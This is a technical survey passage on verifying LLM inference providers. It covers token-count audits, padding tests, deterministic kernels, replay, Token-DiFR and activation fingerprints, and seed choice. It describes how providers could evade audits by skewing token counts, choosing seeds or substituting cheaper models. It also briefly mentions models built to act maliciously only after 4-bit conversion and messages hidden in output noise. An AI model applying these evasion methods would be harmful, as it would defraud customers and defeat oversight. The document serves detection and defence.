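When the customer can see the reasoning, only the way of splitting it remains in doubt. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, give an auditor the model's token probabilities, from which the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each text. With $E_i$ for the reported count minus this estimate, the auditor keeps a running score:

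$$M_0 = 1, \qquad M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1 + \lambda E_i)$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how much weight each answer gets. If the provider is honest, the $E_i$ average zero and the score has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20, the threshold at which the auditor flags the provider. If $\lambda$ is 0.01 and the provider adds 50 tokens to every answer, the score grows by half with each answer and passes 20 at the eighth. In the experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

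Hoque and colleagues got past this test by reporting too few tokens for most answers. They added 10,000 tokens to every tenth answer and subtracted 41 from each of the others, which raised the total by 50.85% over 1,000 answers without triggering an alarm. This works because the score is multiplied by a new factor after each answer. With $\lambda$ at 0.01 again, nine answers that are each 41 tokens short shrink the score to less than 1% of its starting value. The overcount then multiplies it by 101, so the score is 13% lower after ten answers than at the start, although the provider has charged for 9,631 extra tokens.

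A customer who can see the text can detect the most extreme version by comparing the token count with the number of characters, because an English text can't contain more tokens than characters. The reported figures imply an honest count of about 1,900 tokens for a text of roughly 6,600 characters, so a count of 11,900 would fail this check. By the same arithmetic, a provider that keeps each count below the number of characters could still make a net overcharge of about 23%.

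Hoque and colleagues conclude that the evidence has to come from something the provider doesn't control. Secure hardware that counts tokens and signs the total would be enough to verify the bill for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the provider could feed padding to the counter, so the count would also have to be tied to the model's computation, for example by a cryptographic proof.

### Padding with real tokens

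A provider can also report token counts correctly but make the model produce more tokens, for instance with a hidden instruction to explain at length. Chen, Zhang and colleagues published a test for this in *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (September 2026). The auditor sends each question twice, the second time asking for a longer answer. An ordinary service then writes much more, while a service that already pads its answers lengthens them only a little. The test uses 20 questions, sent in 40 calls, and needs neither the model's weights nor the provider's help. On four open-weight models, it flagged the provider in 85.1% of audits, averaged over providers that pad anywhere from none to all of their requests. False alarms averaged below 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model when its hidden instructions only told it to be helpful. The test assumes that the provider reports its counts honestly,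 so it would miss every trick that Hoque and colleagues used.

Chen and colleagues then tested 15 commercial services and flagged seven, but did not claim that any of them cheats on purpose. The flags may be wrong, because six of the seven services scored exactly at the threshold, which the researchers had set using the open-weight models. All seven also advertised GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 models, while the four services that advertised the older GPT-4o mini scored zero. Newer models may respond less to a request for length.

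Customers can also limit the number of output tokens per request. This caps the bill whatever the provider does, but the limit may cut off the lease summary before it gets to the penalty.

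## Running the request again: numerical noise and deterministic services

A signed receipt and a correct bill don't show that the specified model wrote the lease summary. The most direct way to find out is for the verifier to do a reference run, putting the same 40 pages through the same model with the same settings and seed, and comparing the two texts. On an ordinary service, numerical noise could well make the texts differ even if the provider was honest. Engineers now understand where this noise comes from and can remove it, and the overhead of doing so has fallen a lot since 2025.

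### How the order of a sum changes the result

Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is exactly 1,012. Adding from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the other two fours, so the total is 1,000. If the computer adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1,000 and the second gives 8, and their sum, 1,008, rounds to 1,010.

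Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. Each logit depends on a very large number of such sums.

### From a busy server to a different text

Models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Small programs called kernels carry out each step. To keep the GPUs busy, a provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish.

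Kernels adapt to that size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel that has to add four numbers for each request on a chip with two processors. If the batch contains one request, each processor adds two of the numbers and the kernel combines the results. If it contains four requests, there is enough work for each processor to handle whole requests, adding each one's four numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request gets 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

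In a real model, the resulting shift in the logits is usually too small to change a token unless the two highest logits nearly tie. *LLM-42* ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a loaded server, and compared the answers. Many pairs matched for hundreds of tokens, and some for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately. The changes can also affect more than wording, as *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found when load alone changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

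Temperature 0 doesn't prevent this. In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The service always chose the token with the highest logit, so the texts differed because the logits changed with the batch size.

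For the customer with the lease, the noise comes mostly from how many other people are using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines showed that it rarely comes from races, in which the processors on a GPU add their results in whatever order they finish, though this is a common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same bits each time, and the kernels that language models use to produce text normally avoid races. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found races only in certain kernels for models with compressed weights. In the same experiments, the number of requests in a batch affected the result, but the content of the other requests never did.

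Besides batch size, chunking and caching can change the order of addition. An engine, the program that schedules requests and runs the kernels, may process a long lease in several chunks, and where it splits the text can depend on the load. It may also reuse stored intermediate results if another customer has just sent the same standard form.

### Fixing the order of addition

The first widely adopted remedy was to make every kernel add in the same order at any batch size. Thinking Machines calls such kernels batch-invariant. In the example with four numbers, the kernel would always add in pairs, even when giving each processor complete rows would be faster.

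Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, also needs a rule for splitting up those earlier tokens. A standard kernel sets the number of parts according to how many processors it can occupy, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead. At a size of 256, the same 1,000 tokens always give three full parts and one of 232. With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt produced the same text.

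SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source engines, have since added deterministic modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) recommends SGLang's mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower, and vLLM's *Batch Invariance* calls that engine's mode a beta feature. Every request in a batch has to use the slower kernels, even if only one customer needs a repeatable answer. In a test reported in *LLM-42*, SGLang produced a total of 931 tokens per second when all eleven requests were ordinary, but only 415 when one of the eleven had to be repeatable.

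*LLM-42*, published in January 2026, avoids this by letting the fast kernels run as usual and correcting their output afterwards. The engine generates a few dozen tokens at whatever batch size results from the current load, then recomputes them in a pass of fixed size, which always adds in the same order. If the passes agree, the engine sends the tokens to the customer. Otherwise it keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, takes the next one from the checking pass, discards the rest and continues from there. Requests that don't need repeatable text skip the check. The check runs inside the provider's system and proves nothing to the customer, but it makes the text repeatable, so an outside verifier can rerun the request later.

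The share of tokens the engine discards depends on the model. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LLM-42 discarded 18% of the tokens it first generated with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts. The higher rate may be because a rounding difference can send a token through different parts in the two passes, so that they then perform different calculations.

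CoRun, their own system from August 2026, keeps the batch size constant instead. It processes each new prompt alone, then generates answers in batches of exactly 256 slots, filling empty slots with dummy tokens. This works because most standard kernels treat every slot in a batch alike, so a request gets the same result in any slot as long as the batch size stays the same. A full server wastes little computation on dummy tokens. With a single active request, though, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 slots. It therefore suits large offline jobs, while LLM-42 is better for a public service with varying load.

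None of these methods deals with a change in the number of GPUs. Providers often split each layer of a large model among several GPUs (tensor parallelism). Each GPU adds up its own share of the numbers, and the GPUs then combine their totals. One GPU might add the four numbers from left to right, while two GPUs would add them in pairs, so the results would again be 1,000 and 1,010. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, avoid this by adding numbers in the same tree of pairs within each GPU and between GPUs. They ran mathematics problems in 12 configurations, with one to eight GPUs and three batch sizes. On one problem set, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 12 different texts per problem with standard kernels, about eight with batch-invariant kernels and one with the fixed tree. A verifier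 with two GPUs could therefore check a provider that used eight of the same type.

The newest approach, from November 2026, is also among those with the least overhead. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already add in the same order at every batch size, and that the noise arises because the engine switches between kernels as the load changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that control the switching and fixes them before the service starts. The provider can tune these values to its traffic, but should then include them in the specification, because a verifier who uses different values may get different bits.

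| Method | What no longer affects the text | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines) | Load | 62% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode (LMSYS) | Load | 34% more time on average |
| *LLM-42* | Load, for chosen requests | 2% fewer tokens per second with one such request in eleven |
| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | Load | 68% more time for one writing step, compared with 356% for batch-invariant kernels |
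| Fixed tree (Zhang and colleagues) | Load and number of GPUs | 22% to 63% more time |
| Detent (Xin and colleagues) | Load | 4% to 17% more time per token |

These figures come from different models, chips and workloads, so they give only a rough ranking. LMSYS measured its 34% with a small model on one GPU. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs and found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM could take several times as long per token as the standard settings, and about ten times as long in the worst case.

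Providers also have a reason to adopt these methods for training their own models. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another recalculates their probabilities to train the model, and small numerical differences between the two can make training collapse. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes using batch-invariant kernels throughout training and inference with minimal overhead. A provider that already runs such kernels could offer customers repeatable answers with little additional overhead.

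### Deterministic modes can still fail

Turning on a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee repeatable results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines an inference system as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state always get bitwise-identical logits and identical tokens. The model and deployment must stay the same, but the load, the chunks and the stored results may vary.

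They then varied each of these in vLLM and SGLang. With a Llama model, vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison. SGLang's did too with one attention kernel, but with another, the logits from generating a text matched those from reading it back in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With a small Gemma model, both engines failed some comparisons of every kind.

A verifier who already has the provider's answer can read it in a single pass instead of writing it again token by token. Reading is typically 10 to 100 times as efficient, according to *LLM-42*. But if the two methods give different bits, an honest provider will fail a bit-for-bit comparison.

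Qin and colleagues also built an engine, Vosti, and used software tools to prove that it meets their definition, assuming the compiler translates the kernels correctly. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. In their tests, it generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

### Recording the load instead of removing its effect

If the same batch size always gives the same bits, a provider can keep its fast kernels and record the batch sizes. Cankaya tested this with unmodified engines. Repeated runs matched exactly when the GPU type, software versions, number format, tensor parallelism and batch size were the same. Two A100 cards from different hosting companies also gave identical results. Of these conditions, only the batch size changes while the service runs, so the provider has to record one extra integer for each step of the model, or roughly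 1,000 integers for a 1,000-token summary.

A provider that records false batch sizes will often fail the replay, because the wrong size tends to give different bits. It won't always fail, since some neighbouring sizes gave the same results. Qin and colleagues' findings also suggest that a busy service would have to record how it divided each prompt and which stored results it reused.

Cankaya has in mind verifying agreements between rival countries to limit AI development, a more demanding use than checking a lease summary. Any tolerance for numerical noise gives a dishonest operator opportunities to cheat, for example by hiding messages in small changes to the output or running unreported requests alongside the declared ones. Exact replay removes those opportunities because it requires the outputs to match exactly.

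The same work shows that a verifier doesn't always need the provider's type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor and predicts their results bit for bit. Some GPU instructions give only approximate results, so the program looks them up, in one case in a 4-gigabyte table that covers every possible input. Cankaya mostly tested the program on single parts of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but also checked one complete pass through the model. Such a program is presumably far slower than a GPU, which would limit it to occasional checks.

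### EigenAI's byte-for-byte replay

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service designed for exact replay. Each request fixes the software package, GPU type, driver version, sampling rule and seed, and can include a hash of any outside documents or tool results the prompt relies on. The provider runs the request with kernels that add numbers in a fixed order, signs hashes of the request and the answer, and publishes both texts in encrypted form. Requests normally aren't rerun, but if someone challenges the answer within a set period, other machines repeat the request and check whether every byte is the same.

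The developers ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs. Over 10,000 runs, the hashes of the prompts, logits and tokens all matched. None matched between an H100 and the older A100. The developers also found that faulty memory had caused mismatches during testing, and fixed this by turning on error correction. Without that fix, an honest provider with a defective memory chip could have appeared to be cheating.

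EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* puts the added delay at about 1.8%. This is lower than the figures for vLLM and SGLang, but EigenAI uses a different engine, llama.cpp, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Cankaya's program reproduces one chip's results on another by imitating the first chip's rounding, so EigenCloud goes too far in describing the mismatch between GPU types as a matter of physics that no engineering can get around.

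### Random but repeatable

The Feynman runs involved no random draws and still couldn't be repeated reliably. Conversely, a process can be stochastic (it uses chance) and also reproducible (someone else can obtain the same result again). For example, if a service samples at temperature 0.8 but records the seed and uses deterministic arithmetic, a verifier can reproduce its answers exactly.

Even with the same seed, a request can get different random numbers on a busy server, because ordinary sampling functions can draw them in an order that depends on the batch. LMSYS replaced the sampling function in SGLang with one that calculates the random numbers from a hash of the request's seed. CoRun attaches the random-number generator to the request rather than to its place in the batch.

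Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun at temperature 0.6 with 32 prompts, first one at a time and then together, and every token matched. But they checked at most eight tokens per answer, too few to tell us much about a lease summary. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They also sampled at random with fixed seeds, but allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens and got the same text in all 12 configurations.

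So a verifier can replay the customer's request even at a temperature of 0.8, but it needs the seed. Without the seed, it can only calculate how likely the summary was.

### What still prevents a replay

To rerun the request, the verifier needs the model's weights, which many commercial providers keep secret. The provider could rerun it instead, but it already knows which text is supposed to come out, so its report would add little evidence. A report from an independent auditor with access to the weights would be more convincing.

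Even a cooperative provider may no longer have what the verifier needs. Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that a company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or withdraw it. The customer's dispute begins months after the summary, and the provider may have replaced the model by then. The software matters as well as the weights. In Cankaya's tests, major updates to the kernel libraries changed the model's internal values by 1% to 5%. A contract that promises replay would have to specify how long the provider keeps the old weights and software, and on what type of GPU they will run. Where exact replay isn't possible, the verifier has to allow some tolerance when comparing the runs.

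Tools create another gap in what a rerun can prove. If the lease assistant searched a public register of complaints about the landlord, the same search may return something else today. The verifier therefore has to feed the recorded result back to the model instead of repeating the search. A match then shows that the model produced this answer from the recorded result, but not that the result came from the register. The verifier needs a receipt from the register to prove that.

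Finally, writing an answer again takes about as much computing as writing it the first time. Random checks keep the expense down. Suppose the provider sends one request in twenty to a cheaper model, and an auditor replays 60 requests chosen at random. The chance of picking at least one that the cheaper model answered is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

If the provider cheats on only one request in a thousand, the auditor needs to replay about 3,000 randomly chosen requests to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. This number barely depends on whether the provider handles ten thousand requests or ten million. For the audit to work, the provider must have signed its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

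### What a match proves

A match shows that the specified process produces this text. For a long answer, it is also strong evidence that the provider ran that process, because a different model would almost certainly produce a different token somewhere in a 1,000-token summary. A match on a one-word answer is much weaker evidence, since many models would output "yes" to the same question. Comparing the logits as well as the text makes even a short answer hard to imitate.

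A provider could still pass the replay check by returning a stored answer to an identical earlier request with the same seed. The customer loses little, because a new run would have produced the same text. Letting the provider choose the seed is more serious, because it could try a hundred seeds, return the answer it likes best and pass the replay with that seed. The customer can prevent this by choosing the seed, or by having the provider commit to one before seeing the request.

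A replay also repeats mistakes. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not cover whether the logits are the ones the model was meant to produce. A software fault like the one that put Thai characters into Anthropic's answers to English requests could pass a replay check if the verifier used the same faulty software and seed, because both runs would contain the same stray characters.

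In the lease example, too, if the specified model left out the penalty clause with the customer's seed, every exact replay will omit it. Only runs with new seeds can show whether the customer was unlucky or the model is poor at this task.

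## Checking sampled tokens against a reference run with a shared seed

An exact replay can fail when the verifier's GPU or software differs from the provider's, even if the provider was honest. A shared seed still allows a close comparison because both sides use the same random numbers, which leaves only one possible next token at nearly every position. The verifier can measure how far each token in the provider's text is from the one the reference run selects.

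### Gumbel-max sampling

Most engines use Gumbel-max sampling to draw tokens. The engine first removes the tokens that top-k and top-p exclude. For each remaining token $i$, it generates a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 from the seed, turns it into noise $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$, and selects the token with the highest total:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

The double logarithm gives the noise a Gumbel distribution, so each token is selected with exactly its softmax probability.

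Suppose the lease summary has reached the words "The tenant", and three tokens can come next at temperature 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| must | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| may | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| should | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

"Must" has the highest logit, but the noise raises "may" above it. A verifier with the same seed generates the same noise, so it expects "may".

### The Token-DiFR score

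Karvonen and colleagues turn this comparison into a score, Token-DiFR. With $t^*$ for the token in the provider's text and $\hat{t}$ for the one the verifier expects,

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

All the logits come from the reference run. If the two tokens agree, the score is 0. If the provider's summary has "must" here, the score is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, and "should" would score 2.3. An honest provider could have produced "must" only if numerical noise had changed the gap between the two logits by 0.3.

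That is unusual but possible. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, about one honest token in a thousand scored above 0.12, so a single score of 0.3 in a 1,000-token summary proves little. When the provider stored the weights in a 4-bit format, about one token in a hundred scored above 1.04. The verifier therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs. A token that top-k or top-p should have excluded gets an infinite score, so the method caps each score to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average.

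A rule that rejected any answer with a mismatch would reject too many honest answers to be useful. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) compared honest runs of four models under a shared seed. The runs disagreed on only 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens, but between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one mismatch. Most mismatches were at near ties. The runs picked different tokens 10% to 40% of the time where the two highest totals were closest, but less than 0.1% of the time where they were furthest apart. A mismatch like "should" in the example is therefore much stronger evidence than one between two nearly tied tokens.

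### Reading is cheaper than writing

A verifier can process a finished text in a single run of the model, whereas generating 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 runs. Each of those runs has to move the weights from the GPU's memory to its processors, which takes longer than the arithmetic. The verifier also computes the logits from the provider's text, so one mismatch doesn't invalidate the comparison of later tokens.

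Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a model reads three to five times as many tokens per second as it writes. The verifier saves little work on the lease summary, because the provider also reads the 34,000-token lease in one pass. If writing one token takes as much work as reading three to five, the provider's work equals reading 37,000 to 39,000 tokens. The verifier reads 35,000 tokens, the lease plus the 1,000-token summary, so it does only 5% to 10% less work. The saving is much larger for short questions with long answers.

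The verifier needs the weights, the seed and the provider's sampling code, which is typically a few dozen lines. It also needs every token the model generated, so a customer who can't see a model's hidden reasoning can't run the check. Some providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The verifier would then also need a record of how each token was generated. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method for this but have not tested it.

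### What the score detects

The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. The specification required 16-bit weights, temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. For each model, the researchers generated up to a million tokens in each of nine configurations. One followed the specification on the verifier's own setup. Four others followed it but used another type of GPU, four GPUs at once, both of these changes together, or different software. The remaining four violated it by using 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache (the store of intermediate results for earlier tokens), a temperature of 1.1 or the wrong seed.

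The researchers report that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the verifier. The two smaller models reach 99%, but the researchers' detailed figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B are lower, at 97% on the other type of GPU and 95% with the other software. The match rate alone is also a poor test, because 76% to 85% of tokens matched even with the wrong seed. At many positions, one token is so likely that the noise makes no difference.

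The scores separate the cases better. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For 4-bit weights, the AUC passes 0.999 within 300 tokens. However, this measure also counts thresholds that would accuse many honest providers. The results are lower if it covers only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms, as in these figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models:

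| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

One 1,000-token lease summary is therefore enough to detect 4-bit weights. Detecting the 8-bit cache takes about ten summaries, and the result applies to the whole batch, not to any single summary.

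The method missed the higher temperature because a difference in GPUs between an honest provider and the verifier raised token scores more than the temperature did. When an honest provider used an A100 and the verifier an H200, 1% of tokens scored above 0.61. When both used an H200 and the provider sampled at a temperature of 1.1, only 0.1% of tokens scored above 0.21. Any threshold that accepted the honest provider's A100 output would also accept output sampled at the wrong temperature. When provider and verifier used the same GPUs and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every deviation in the study.

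Someone has to decide which differences count as noise. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the alternative software deviated from the reference about as much as the 8-bit cache did, so Karvonen and colleagues left that software out of their main honest baseline. A provider that used it in good faith would have failed the test. The reference's number format also has to match the provider's. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* describes attacks in which a model behaves normally at full precision but maliciously after conversion to 4 bits. Token-DiFR with a full-precision reference flagged even honest 4-bit services. After calibration on honest 4-bit runs, it flagged every malicious model in the paper's tests and no honest ones.

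The risk of a false alarm also grows as a verifier keeps checking answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues control it with a running score that they multiply by a new factor after each answer, much like the score for auditing token counts. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 200 keeps the chance of ever accusing an honest provider below 1%, however long the checks continue. None of their simulated series of 250 honest answers reached that threshold. When they instead raised an alarm at the first token that looked too improbable, more than 98% of honest series triggered it. The guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of requests stay as they were during calibration.

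At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise to reproduce, so a customer needs no help from the provider to check any service that runs a public model. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B this way in November 2025. Groq's output was close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more, but at least two of the three were using an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. But these checks can miss a dishonest provider that serves the right model only at temperature 0. Checking ordinary requests, like the lease summary at 0.8, requires seeds. Karvonen and colleagues point out that if the provider logs the seeds, a verifier can check any recorded request later, which would help a customer who disputes the summary months afterwards.

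### How a provider can fool a test without a seed

If the provider doesn't share its seeds, the verifier can compute the cross-entropy, $-\ln p(t^*)$, where $p(t^*)$ is the probability of the provider's token in the reference run. Text made of likely tokens has a low average. In the example, "must" has a probability of 0.559 and scores 0.58, while "may" has a probability of 0.339 and scores 1.08. The wrong token, "must", gets the better score because the verifier can't tell without the seed that "may" should have been sampled.

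A dishonest provider can exploit this by changing the temperature. With 4-bit weights, the average for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.50 to 0.56, since the quantized model more often picks tokens that are unlikely under the specified model. Lowering the temperature to 0.89 made likely tokens more frequent and reduced the average to 0.46, so a detector that looked for high values did little better than guessing. Flagging low values as well would catch this setting, but some temperature between 0.89 and 1 would bring the average back to about 0.50. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model because a lower temperature doesn't reproduce the tokens that the shared noise selects.

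Cross-entropy remains useful against accidental errors. It detected the temperature of 1.1 that the average Token-DiFR score missed, although it needs roughly five to ten times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect coarser weights. The verifier also has to compare similar kinds of text, because a correctly generated list of consecutive numbers has a much lower cross-entropy than a correctly generated list of random ones.

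### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Comparing tokens discards a lot of information, because a cheaper model often picks the same token as the specified one. Even then, the two models' hidden states differ. A hidden state is the list of several thousand numbers from which a model computes its logits. The provider can save a compressed version of the hidden state, called an activation fingerprint, and send it with the answer. The verifier then runs the specified model on the text and compares the resulting hidden state with the fingerprint, which requires no shared sampling seed.

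*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest numbers in the hidden state, because rounding changes small numbers the most. It stores one such set for every 32 tokens. Listing the positions and values would take 768 bytes, but a polynomial that passes through all 128 points takes 258 bytes. The complete hidden states for 32 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes. For a 1,000-token summary, the polynomials take about 8 kilobytes.

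The verifier recomputes the 128 numbers and compares them with those in the fingerprint. It accepts the fingerprint if at most 38 differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, and the remaining digits of the others differ only slightly. These limits allow for differences caused by changing the type or number of GPUs. In the experiments, the method distinguished changed models, prompts and number formats from honest runs without error. But Karvonen and colleagues found that using one fixed set of limits for all models misses smaller deviations, such as more coarsely rounded weights.

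Their alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the hidden state $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that both sides generate from a shared number. This reduces 4,096 or more numbers to a handful, often eight or fewer. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so the verifier can compare the short lists directly:

$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{a}$ is the hidden state in the reference run. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with 4-bit weights, two tokens gave an AUC above 0.999, or 0.985 if only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms count. Four tokens gave perfect separation, compared with about 1,000 for Token-DiFR. Detecting the 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 at that false-alarm limit took this many bytes per token:

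| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU type | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100 and verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

At low false-alarm rates, Activation-DiFR was no better than guessing at detecting that a provider had used the wrong seed, because its fingerprints don't cover the random draw that selects each token. The fingerprints show only that the text is consistent with the specified model, so a smaller model may still have generated it.

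Karvonen and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating gains the provider little, because it has to run the specified model anyway to make the fingerprints, but the gain looks larger under their own estimate of reading speed. If the small model needs a tenth of the specified model's computing time, and reading takes a fifth to a third as long as writing, the provider can produce an answer and its fingerprints in 30% to 43% of the computing time an honest run would need. The saving would again be smaller for a short summary of a long lease.

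Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *INTELLECT-2*, where they trained a 32-billion-parameter model using computers contributed by strangers. The contributors' machines generated practice answers and attached TOPLOC fingerprints, which slowed generation by only about 1%. To catch text from smaller models, the verifier also checked each token's probability under the specified model. Most of these probabilities are near 1 in text from the specified model, while text from a smaller model adds a second cluster near 0. Long answers take more computation, so contributors also had a reason to stop early. The verifier therefore rejected an answer below the maximum length unless it ended with the model's own stop token, at a probability above 10%. A small model that closely imitates the large one would presumably produce a weaker second cluster. Combining fingerprints with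 Token-DiFR gives stronger evidence, because together they check both the computation and the sampling.

### Who chooses the seed

As with exact replay, a provider that chooses the seed can search for an answer it likes. Suppose a landlords' association runs the summary service and would rather not mention the penalty. The specified model omits it in 5% of runs. With $p$ for the chance of the preferred answer and $n$ for the number of seeds the provider tries, the chance of finding at least one such answer is

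$$1-(1-p)^n = 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

for 20 seeds. In EigenAI, Alves and colleagues have the operator's receipt record the seed and sampling rule. That works if the customer set the seed. A provider that had tried 20 would simply record the successful one.

Writing 20 summaries takes 20 times as much compute as writing one, so a provider would do it only when the content matters enough. For one-word answers, the search takes almost no extra compute, because the logits for the first token don't depend on the seed. The provider can compute them once and then try thousands of seeds. With 5,000 tries, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand turns up more than 99% of the time.

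The simplest remedy is to fix the seed in advance, for example as the hash of the contract number and the request number. Jaghouar and colleagues used a similar formula to stop contributors from picking easy problems. The contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determined the seed, which in turn determined the problems the contributor had to solve. Such a formula prevents selection only if nobody can manipulate its inputs. A contributor who could register many addresses might try several to get easier problems. Known seeds also let the customer cheat. If the model is public, the customer could reword a request until the next seed gives a bad answer, then submit it and demand a refund.

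Generating the seed jointly prevents both sides from choosing it:

1. The provider picks a random number $a$ and sends the customer a commitment to it.
2. The customer sends the lease and a random number $b$.
3. The provider reveals $a$, and both sides use $H(a, b)$ as the seed.

The provider fixed $a$ before it knew $b$, and the customer chose $b$ without knowing $a$, so the seed is unpredictable if either of them picked at random. But the provider can calculate the seed as soon as $b$ arrives, generate the summary, and falsely report a crash if it dislikes the result. The contract should require any second attempt to use the same seed.

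A verifiable random function needs fewer messages. The provider publishes a public key before it receives any requests and keeps the matching secret key. For each request, the function combines the secret key with the request to produce a seed and a proof that anyone can check with the public key. Only one seed is valid for each request, so the provider can't choose it, and the customer can't predict it without the secret key. The request should include a fresh random number from the customer. Otherwise, a provider that expects many requests containing the same standard lease could compute the seed beforehand and adjust something else, such as the wording of its prompt template.

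Even with a fair seed, the provider has some freedom over the output if the verifier tolerates near ties. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, honestly generated answers averaged between 0.8 and 5.5 mismatches, depending on the model. A provider that could choose between two tokens at five near ties could compare up to 32 versions of the lease summary and return the one it preferred, though many would differ only in wording. Deterministic kernels would remove this freedom, as would software like Cankaya's, which reproduces a GPU's rounding exactly.

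### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Honest providers can use these checks to find their own mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues cite one sampling bug at Anthropic, but InfoQ (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. A routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused token-generation errors that produced stray Thai and Chinese characters. The third fault, a compiler bug in the top-k step, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

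The compiler bug shows how long a sampling fault can go unnoticed. Anthropic says that on 25 August it deployed the code that triggered the bug. It withdrew the code from Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but not from Opus 3 until 12 September, after users' complaints about that model were found to match the bug. Anthropic also replaced its approximate method of finding the top-k tokens with an exact one. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

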